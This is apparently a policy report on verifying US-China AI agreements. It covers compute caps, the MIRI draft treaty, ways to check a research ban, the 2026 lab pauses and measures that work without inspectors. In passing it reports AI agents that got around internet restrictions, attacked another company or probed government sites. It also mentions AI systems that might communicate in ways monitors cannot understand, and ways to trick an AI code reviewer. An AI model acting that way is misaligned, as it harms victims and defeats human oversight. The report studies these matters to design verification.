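Fear could also help. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking model, had prompted discussions about reviving an emergency channel. A serious accident might do more, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear cooperation. According to a summary by New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can also make arms control possible between rivals.

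Governments would be less willing to grant access if there were any sign that one side was using inspections to spy or to choose targets, or if a prosecution for chip smuggling relied on inspectors' notes. Access will also become harder to negotiate if militaries move more of their work into commercial data centres.

The scope of the first request also matters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends starting with trial inspections of only the largest clusters, designed to protect trade secrets. It notes that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a model for inspections. But inspections under the INF treaty began a month after it took effect in 1988, because the negotiators had already written the procedures. American and Chinese experts could draft and rehearse procedures before their governments agree to any limit.

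A rehearsal might involve one commercial data centre in each country, chosen by the host. The rehearsal would provide almost no evidence of compliance, since each host would pick a site where it had nothing to hide. But both sides would learn how long a count takes, which secrets the covers fail to hide, and whether the inspectors and the operator can agree on what they saw.

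## Could a halt to training or research be verified?

A limit on training compute still lets developers train models that use less. Other proposals would slow frontier development or stop it for years. These are harder to check, partly because some forbid work that leaves very little evidence.

### From a halt to an agreed pace

The table sets out four promises the two governments might consider.

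| Promise | What stays legal | Hardest violation to find | Checking it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training runs above 10^26 FLOP | All smaller runs | A run split between hidden sites | Lists of large clusters and accounts of their use |
| No frontier training at all | Running existing models | Further training of an existing model in a data centre that serves customers | Telling training from inference on nearly all AI chips |
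| No research that improves general-purpose AI | Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis | A new idea tested on a few chips | Access to people, code and research plans |
| A slower agreed pace | Training and research up to a set rate | Moving slightly faster than agreed | Measuring how fast each side is moving |

If an agreement bans only huge training runs, monitors can ignore any group of chips too small to complete one. A halt to all frontier training would require them to watch smaller groups too, because developers can improve an existing model with far less compute than it took to train. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 10^23 operations in seven hours, enough for a substantial round of further training. Monitors would probably learn of this training only afterwards, unless devices in the data centre detected it as it started. A ban on research would also require monitoring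 people, since a few of them could break it with a single server.

An agreed pace of growth may be the hardest limit to check, though it sounds the mildest. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If both sides agreed that it should only double each year, outsiders couldn't reliably tell permitted growth from a violation using estimates like Epoch AI's for Claude Opus 4, which has a fourfold range.

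There is no agreed unit for measuring the pace of research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had increased their output about fourfold, which Anthropic suspects is also too high. A foreign government would probably find a developer's acceleration at least as hard to measure.

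### What the MIRI draft would require

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt frontier training and ban research that advances general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. Training would fall into three bands:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train without telling anyone.
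- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would submit their code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal. For further training of models that already existed, the cap would be 10^23.

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would forbid developers to train another model with that much compute. The draft sets a low cap because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do.

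Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger building and use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified that it had been destroyed, so a country couldn't hide chips by reporting them as scrapped.

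A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. Inspectors could make up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and the host would have 24 hours to let them in. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments everything the technical body learns, and a veto would look suspicious. Even so, the rule removes the main advantage of a challenge inspection, that the host isn't supposed to be able to refuse.

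### Why a 16-chip limit means so many sites

Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, they could perform 10^22 operations in a week and 10^24 in two years. The drafters set the limit at 16 chips because few individuals own that many, and because exceeding the cap with fewer chips would take impractically long.

A country with a million H100-equivalents would need ten sites to house them in clusters of 100,000, 100 sites for clusters of 10,000, and nearly 59,000 sites for clusters of 17, just above the limit. No country would spread all its chips so thinly, but one that cheated would only need to spread some of them. The draft rates clusters of 100,000 chips as easy to find and those of 10,000 as probably fairly easy. It's unclear whether monitors could find clusters of 1,000, and clusters of fewer than 100 may be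 quite difficult to find. A cluster of 17 chips would draw about 25 kW, far too little to stand out in a satellite image.

Each country's own authorities would therefore do most of the searching. With foreign inspectors watching, they can read sales records, question technicians and require owners to report their chips. This works if the government wants to find the chips. If it is hiding them, its rival would have to rely on intelligence and 20 inspections a year. At that rate, visiting 1,000 suspect buildings would take 50 years.

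Clusters below the limit are also a problem, because they are legal but could be networked to get around it. If 100 groups of 16 chips worked together over the internet without losing any speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week, though slow connections would make it take longer. The draft forbids such networking, but the only physical evidence of a violation would be the traffic between otherwise legal machines.

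The drafters also consider a staged start, with clusters above 100,000 chips declared in the first ten days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. Monitors could then begin with the buildings they can find, but owners of small clusters would have more time to hide them.

### Why ideas leave less evidence than large runs

The training cap wouldn't stay effective for long without a ban on research. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about two chips within two years. Methods can also improve suddenly. The draft quotes one estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery, kept secret, would make 1,000 hidden chips as useful as 7,200.

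The draft would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, making AI chips, and designing faster or more efficient ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check such restrictions. Scher co-wrote the draft and uses it as his example, but leaves open exactly which research a treaty should forbid.

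The physical evidence he describes is limited. A 2025 study by Peter Barnett, another of the drafters, found that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100-equivalents is half the size of the largest cluster an owner could keep unregistered, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the compute that would require a report. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

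A halt to large training runs would be easier to verify than a halt to research. A large run needs a building, a power supply and thousands of purchased chips, whereas a new idea may fit in an email and may take only a day or two to test on one server.

However, many ideas that work in small tests fail at larger scale, so a serious programme eventually needs a bigger cluster. Scher suggests watching for this step. Anyone training a model on registered chips would submit the code, and inspectors or an automated program would check it for relevant new methods. A secret team could still invent a method, but couldn't use it on the country's largest known computers without revealing it. This check would fail if the team had a large hidden data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge for a research ban.

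### The 28 methods

Scher's 28 methods fall into four groups.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | The work needs few chips and may need few people |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Violators can do the work somewhere else |
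| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what people ask models to do | They don't cover undeclared chips |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Keeping capable models and trade secrets from leaking | They delay a violator but don't show compliance |

Five of the 28 aren't verification in the usual sense. One would have national leaders declare publicly that secret AI research is a serious offence, even when a superior orders it.

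Automated code review seems promising for companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. An AI system would read all their code and report only possible violations, so inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. But inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI system. Other methods are easier to carry out but weaker. For example, five employees from different divisions could sign a statement that their company does no forbidden research, but Scher thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent violator.

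The number of people to watch is manageable for now. The draft puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. Interviewing each person for half a day once a year would take about 13 teams, each working 200 days. Scher's broader estimate of relevant researchers is in the tens of thousands, and interviewing that many would take several times as many teams.

A ban would also deter many people without inspections, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If the rate of progress fell in proportion, training methods that now improve threefold each year would improve by only 1% to 12% a year. Even at the upper end, they would take ten years to improve as much as they now do in one.

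Scher is nevertheless uncertain how easy a research ban would be to verify and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Governments could start using whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence fairly quickly, but many of the methods for monitoring chips still need a lot of development.

### When AI systems do the research

Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. An experiment from April 2026 suggests how small an AI-run research project could be. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using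 about $18,000 of computing, which is less than 4% of the price of 16 H100s. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

If AI did the work, fewer people would know about a violation. In the earlier whistleblower example, a project with 200 insiders had a 63% chance of exposure in a year. With five, the chance would be about 2.5%. The violator also wouldn't need to recruit rare experts, whom an intelligence agency might notice. Anyone with a copy of a capable model and enough chips could run many artificial researchers instead.

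AI systems that do research are in some ways easier to monitor than human researchers. Monitors could record everything a model reads and writes, which would raise fewer objections than doing the same to a scientist. Data centres could also refuse to run unapproved models. But users might disguise forbidden research as other work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* also raises the possibility that AI systems will communicate in ways people can't understand. And because running a model takes relatively few chips, monitoring would have to cover almost all chips.

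A halt would be easier to agree on before such models exist, because monitors could then concentrate on training. Afterwards, they would also have to check what people do with models that are already trained. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, so there may not be much time left.

### The case for building the tools first

In the same document, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that continued in secret could take the lead.

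On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technology and institutions that would let the world control the speed of automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarises the problem as one in which no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

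OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By one early count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The signers included many senior researchers. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague. The letter doesn't specify a tool or a threshold, which probably made it easier for people to sign even if they disagreed about whether a slowdown is needed.

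Nuclear testing shows why it may help to develop verification tools early. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. It didn't take effect until 1990, partly because US officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988, each side measured a test at the other's site in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped settle the dispute. A 16-year delay would make most AI agreements useless.

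*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, cites that experiment as a model. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is also producing some evidence by developing a pilot system that records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200s and reruns the work. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes the failures too. Amodo wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most, such as "these chips are only running models, not training them", because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

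### The case against

Critics doubt that better tools would make a pause work. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that states wouldn't want rivals to inspect their technology and would have strong incentives to cheat. Even if others caught a powerful government cheating, they couldn't force it to comply. In the first section's formula, L would be close to zero, so detection would deter very little.

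If one side violates the halt, the other can punish it by resuming its own development, which doesn't need anyone's cooperation. This threat is strong if the violation is detected early. It is much weaker if the violator has already used a forbidden model to speed up its research, because the other side may not be able to catch up. The more a small head start matters, the closer to certain detection has to be, but monitors are most likely to miss small violations.

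The tools are also immature. Amodo's pilot covers one rack, while an agreement would have to cover millions of chips. The MIRI drafters expect chip features for secure remote monitoring to take another two to five years, so their plan would start with inspectors at the sites.

The Internet Governance Project adds that an effective pause would involve systematic surveillance of computing worldwide. Scher shares some of this concern, noting that governments could misuse his methods to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Those methods include monitoring software on researchers' work devices.

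The most immediate obstacle is that neither government has asked for a slowdown. Trump ruled out "brakes" in September and was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a speech on 10 November about the dialogue with China, Bessent warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" and didn't list the pace of AI development among the dialogue's subjects.

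China's accounts of the September and November summits mention risks, benefits and human control, but not a slowdown. The bluntest Chinese statement, that "development is paramount", came from Gao Wen, a government adviser rather than a minister.

A government that rejects a general slowdown may still hold back a particular model. Fortune reports that OpenAI had to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after US officials found its capabilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's models. A government that holds back a model would probably like to know whether its rival does the same.

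### Could outsiders have confirmed the 2026 pauses?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

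In September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). That wording could mean all training or only training in which models use tools. An outsider would have had to ask which it meant before checking the pause.

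There is no public sign that anyone outside the companies confirmed these pauses. Satellite images would have been little help, because the same data centres could keep serving customers and doing other training. Power sensors, had anyone installed them, might not have reliably distinguished training from customer use, because a model spends much of its time during reinforcement learning producing answers, as it does for customers. Embedded evaluators could have read the logs, but Anthropic and OpenAI didn't promise to admit any until September. Employees might have exposed a false claim, but in the earlier example, 200 insiders would have only about a 4% chance of doing so within two weeks.

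Even the reason for OpenAI's September training pause was unclear. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, attributed it to an agent that had got around internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), linked it to incidents over the summer.

Outsiders can confirm a change in public access much more easily than a halt to training or research. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Fortune reported, any customer could see that the models were unavailable. Anyone can also see whether a company has released a planned model, but not whether its staff are using it.

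The pauses were probably real. OpenAI had just found that its agents had attacked another company, so it had its own reasons to stop, and an employee exposing a false statement would have embarrassed it. But an official in Beijing would have had to take OpenAI's word that the August pause had begun and, later, that it had ended.

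## Which measures give real assurance without inspectors?

Outsiders struggled to confirm the 2026 pauses because nearly all the evidence was inside the companies. Other promises leave more evidence outside, or give a government little reason to break them. Three questions help to sort them:

1. Would the other side gain by cheating?
2. Could outsiders see the cheating?
3. Would they see it in time to respond?

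The more a government would gain by cheating, the higher the chance of timely detection has to be. For comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that in its safeguards modelling, the IAEA aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material.

The first question is partly a matter of opinion. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which no state wants to build superintelligence if it has even limited trust that the others aren't building it. If so, there would be little cheating to deter. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) weighs how much a defection raises a state's chance of winning the race against how much it raises the risk of catastrophe.

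Suppose winning is worth 100, a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, and breaking a limit on development raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. A government that thinks breaking the limit also raises the risk of catastrophe by 5 points expects to lose 30 by doing so. One that thinks it raises the risk by only 1 point expects to gain 10. At the November summit, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", VOA reported. So Beijing would be unwise to assume that Washington sees nothing to gain from breaking a limit, and Washington has no better grounds for assuming this about Beijing.

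The table ranks the main measures by a rough judgement of how much assurance each could give if neither side admits inspectors or installs devices.

| Measure | Gain from cheating | Visible from outside? | In time? | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hotline | Almost none | Yes, through test messages | Yes | High, except in a crisis |
| Joint research project | Small | Yes, to the partner | Yes | High for the project itself |
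| Accurate claims about open-weight models | Small | Yes | Only after release | High for what the released model can do |
| Notice of incidents with foreign victims | Moderate | Usually, once a victim traces the attack | Sometimes | Medium |
| List of data centres above 10 MW | Moderate | Mostly, unless someone hides a site | Often, during construction | Medium |
| Notice of very large training runs | Small for a commercial run, large for a military one | Partly | Sometimes | Medium for commercial runs, low for military ones |
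| Tests of closed models before release | Moderate | Partly, through the public service | Rarely | Low |
| Notice of incidents inside a laboratory | Moderate | No | No | Low |
| Limit on training compute, or a halt | Large | Only if the cheat needs a large new site | Rarely | Low |
| Human control of military decisions | Possibly large in a war | No | No | Very low |

A low rating doesn't mean that the other side is likely to cheat, only that cheating would probably go unnoticed.

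### Promises that both sides want to keep

The American and Chinese militaries already have an agreement that does well on all three questions. They follow rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and a crew knows at once when the other side breaks a rule. In November 2026, officers from both countries met in Shanghai and reviewed a year of compliance, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

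But these talks also show how a channel can fail. They stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and didn't resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. An AI hotline could also go silent during a crisis, when both governments would need it. Both would at least know that it had stopped working and could plan for that, whereas a government that relies on a secret limit might never learn that the limit had failed.

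Joint projects are another promising option. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to pool resources, because members can usually see how the shared institution uses their contributions. Some past projects, such as the European Coal and Steel Community, involved core interests. The United States and China could jointly fund a laboratory that studies how to contain AI agents during tests. Each would see whether the other had sent the promised money and staff, but would learn nothing about the other's work elsewhere.

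### Harm that a victim can report

If an AI agent attacks a company in the other country, the government that should have received a notice can hear about the attack from the victim. Hiding the incident is therefore risky, and the risk grows with the number of victims. If each victim had an independent 30% chance of tracing the attack to its source within a month, a government that hid an incident with five victims would have an 83% chance of being exposed in that month.

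The duty to report should cover unauthorised access to systems in the other country, whatever the cause. If it covered only "loss of control", a government could argue that its developer had never lost control, and the victim couldn't prove otherwise.

The two governments could also hold a yearly review, as in the naval talks. Each would bring a list of incidents its investigators had traced to the other country and compare it with the notices it had received. One missing notice might be a mistake, but several would suggest concealment. The review would come too late to stop the attacks, which is the main reason for a medium rating.

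### Models that anyone can test

A developer gains little by making a false claim about an open-weight model, because anyone with enough hardware can test the claim. This makes open-weight models the best candidates for an agreed red line. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) suggests that states could prohibit models with certain high-risk functions, such as self-replication. Each government could check whether open-weight models comply, using its own staff and computers.

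Checking the published file would still reveal a violation only after the developer had released it. A waiting period could fix this. If the developer gave the other country's testers access to a hosted version two weeks before publishing the weights, the testers would have time to object. The developer should supply a fingerprint of the file at the start of the two weeks, and the published file should match it. The hosted version could still be a different model, but testers could repeat a few of their tests on the published file and compare the results.

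### Claims that outsiders can partly check

Satellite and power data can't show what a site's chips computed, but they can show whether a declared training run was physically possible.

Suppose a developer declares a 60-day run at a site that draws 150 MW, enough for about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the site could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. If the developer declared 5 × 10^26, its notice would be wrong about the site, the dates or the number of chips. But a developer is more likely to understate a run. If it declared 10^26 FLOP and performed twice that, satellite images and power data would still match its notice.

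Hidden sites are a bigger problem, especially if a government works hard to conceal them. Scher and Thiergart assume a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Notices are therefore most useful for commercial runs at known sites, where the developer mainly wants to protect its plans.

### What a country could do alone

A government might also try to reassure its rival without an agreement. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if the technology gave it an overwhelming advantage. They worry that a rival that feared such an advantage might start a war to prevent it. This restraint would limit only how the United States used AI, so it could keep developing the technology as fast as it liked.

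They see two main reasons for disbelief. First, the balance of power may shift, and a penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. Second, the government's intentions may change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

A simplified version of their model shows why spending money on reassurance may not reveal a government's intentions. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 10, and dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 10 for a signal that prevents the war, if the signal costs the same whatever the government does later. The aggressive government would pay up to 110 for the same signal, because it expects to avoid the war and then dominate. A penalty imposed only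 for breaking a promise works better, but in this example it would have to be at least 100.

The table lists the main actions Patell and Guest discuss. They consider the last three speculative.

| Action | What it would cost | Why a rival might not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty | Reputation, if the country breaks the pledge | Voters may not punish a broken promise to a rival, and a dominant country may not care what others think |
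| Appoint officials with a record of restraint | A narrower choice of candidates | Power may change them, or others may replace them |
| Train AI models to refuse to help violate sovereignty | Research effort | Users often find ways around refusals, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove them |
| Give Congress more control over first strikes, covert action and secret AI weapons | Speed and secrecy | The law may have gaps, and the reform may suggest that new weapons are near |
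| Keep AI chips in a third country that can seize or destroy them after a broken promise | Physical control of the chips | The chips may be worth too little, or the country may take them back by force |
| Build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks | Flexibility, and the risk that an enemy tricks them into staying locked | The country may have other weapons, or may trick the sensors itself |
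| Make key systems shut down automatically after a first strike | Serious damage if a false alarm triggers the shutdown | The country may build new systems without the trigger |

An earlier war powers bill illustrates the gaps in the law. It defined significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week, so a quick strike by AI-designed weapons might not count.

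The most convincing step would be to make domination impossible, for example by building only AI systems that can't help with it. But a rival would then have to confirm that every system it knew about was harmless and that no others existed. Ruling out other systems might require tracking large amounts of compute inside the United States, so a unilateral step like this would still need verification.

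Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the rival is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, or whether the United States will get it or would use it aggressively. Several modest actions together might then reassure the rival enough to prevent a war, and they may only need to work until the rival catches up.

Similar reasoning applies to a country that wants to show it is developing AI more slowly. A country gives up little by announcing a pause that nobody can check. Sending 100,000 chips to a third country and giving up remote access to them would be expensive, and easier to confirm because the host could count the chips. But a country that started with a million chips would still have 900,000 at home, and its rival wouldn't know what the country was using them for.

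### A tester from a third country

The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Beijing would probably find an international body or a laboratory in a third country more credible.

Changing the tester doesn't change what it needs to see, however. For an open-weight model, the file is enough. For a closed model, the tester would need:

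- access before release, without the usual filters;
- enough time and computing to test the model properly;
- evidence that the developer later releases the same model;
- access to unreleased models, if its verdict is supposed to cover them.

A developer could provide the first two over the internet. The others need trusted devices or people inside the company. If those people come from an international body, they are in effect inspectors.

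Ansari cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The highest level is designed to detect active deception and includes short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and tests that destroy samples of the hardware. The researchers who proposed the scale say its highest levels are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A remote tester would therefore have to assume that the developer wasn't making elaborate efforts to deceive it, and a rival government would be reluctant to make that assumption.

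The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would have a similar limitation, because it could test only the model the developer brought. To show that the developer used the same model elsewhere, the scheme relies on fingerprints from equipment in the developer's own data centres, which both countries would have to inspect and monitor.

Choosing the tester would also be difficult. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models from both countries, but Britain is an American ally. *The GPT Dilemma* suggests that allied states might be the first to adopt ways of observing each other's models. They would gain experience, though Beijing might see the arrangement as an American bloc. To avoid this, each government could choose a laboratory in a third country, and both laboratories could test the same models. If the laboratories reached the same findings, neither government could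 easily dismiss them.

### A package of three measures

Suppose the two governments agree to the following, with no inspectors:

- They test an incident channel twice a month and use it to report AI attacks on systems in the other country.
- They give notice before any developer starts a training run above 10^26 FLOP.
- Each may test the models that the other's developers release, by downloading the weights or, for closed models, through an ordinary account.

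The parts would help each other. If testers found that a new model was far more capable than its predecessors, and nobody had given notice of a large training run, their government could use the channel to ask why.

The probabilities below are invented to illustrate how uneven the coverage would be. "In time" means early enough for each measure to be useful. For a missing notice, that includes the period after release, when the other side can still demand the details.

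| Violation | Likeliest evidence | Illustrative chance of detection in time |
|---|---|---|
| The hotline fails one time in ten | 24 test messages a year | 0.92 |
| A developer makes a false claim about an open-weight model | Retesting | 0.90 |
| A government hides an attack on five foreign companies | The victims' investigations | 0.83 |
| A developer hides a large run and later releases the model | Outside evidence during the run, or the model's abilities afterwards | 0.76 |
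| A developer hides a large run and keeps the model secret | Satellites, intelligence or a whistleblower | 0.20 |
| A developer reports tests of a weaker model than the closed one it releases | Unexpected results through the public service | 0.20 |
| A military trains a model on chips in a known commercial data centre | Intelligence | 0.05 |

The 0.76 combines a 20% chance of finding the run while it is under way with a 70% chance of noticing its results after release. A developer that keeps the model secret avoids the second risk, so its chance of discovery falls to 20%.

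In the first section's examples, deterrence needed a detection probability above 0.17 when the gain from cheating was small and above 0.67 when it was large. By that standard, the package would deter a company that only wanted to keep its plans private, even if the company never released the model, but not a government that badly wanted a secret military model.

The package would also miss runs below the threshold, further training of existing models, and accidents that stay inside a laboratory. Testing would be uneven because the best American models are closed. American developers might offer access to an unfiltered model to make up for this, perhaps through a third-country tester.

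### The risk of false confidence

A critic might say that this package is worse than nothing because officials will trust it too much. Suppose one government starts with 0.7 confidence that the other is complying, and a year passes without any sign of a violation. Given the probabilities above, its confidence that the other side has not hidden training runs for models it later released should rise to 0.91. Its confidence that there is no large hidden run for a secret model should rise only to 0.74, and its confidence that there is no military project on commercial chips only to 0.71. A minister who hears only that there were "no violations" may apply the highest figure to all three.

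This risk seems greatest for the promise about military decisions, which sounds important but which outsiders cannot check. A report on each measure should therefore describe how that measure could be violated without anyone noticing. Both governments would also need to keep their intelligence agencies looking for secret projects.

Without the package, though, the same projects would be just as hard to find, and each government would know less about everything else. The danger is in giving up something valuable in return for weak evidence. A government needs little trust to answer a hotline, but it would need a great deal to slow its own development because the other side has filed all its notices.

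### Whether stronger measures should wait

Some negotiators might prefer to prove that the modest measures work before seeking stronger ones, for the good political reason that a demand for inspections could delay a useful hotline. But trust doesn't always lead to stronger checks, because rivals that distrust each other need them more than friends do. Under the START I treaty, the United States and Russia could keep inspectors at certain sites around the clock. The later New START treaty dropped permanent monitoring at missile factories and relied more on periodic visits and data exchanges. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that cost and greater trust may explain the change.

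Weak measures can also stay weak. Twenty-eight years after the 1998 naval agreement, the two militaries are still discussing how to avoid accidents, with no limit on either fleet.

Waiting would also take longer. If it takes two years to show that the channel and notices work, and another three to develop and install devices in data centres, starting both now would take three years instead of five. Governments can begin much of this work without the other side's consent. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments develop their own tests, keep some of them secret, and avoid placing AI data centres beside sensitive military equipment. Separate sites would leave inspectors, if they ever came, with fewer unrelated secrets to see. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that checks on exported chips could serve as an early trial.

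Political attitudes can change faster than technology. Baker and colleagues cite the aftermath of the September 11 attacks and the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that severe threats can lead rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. If an AI disaster had the same effect, the two governments might agree within months to a limit they could not verify for years, unless engineers had already built and tested the equipment needed to check it.
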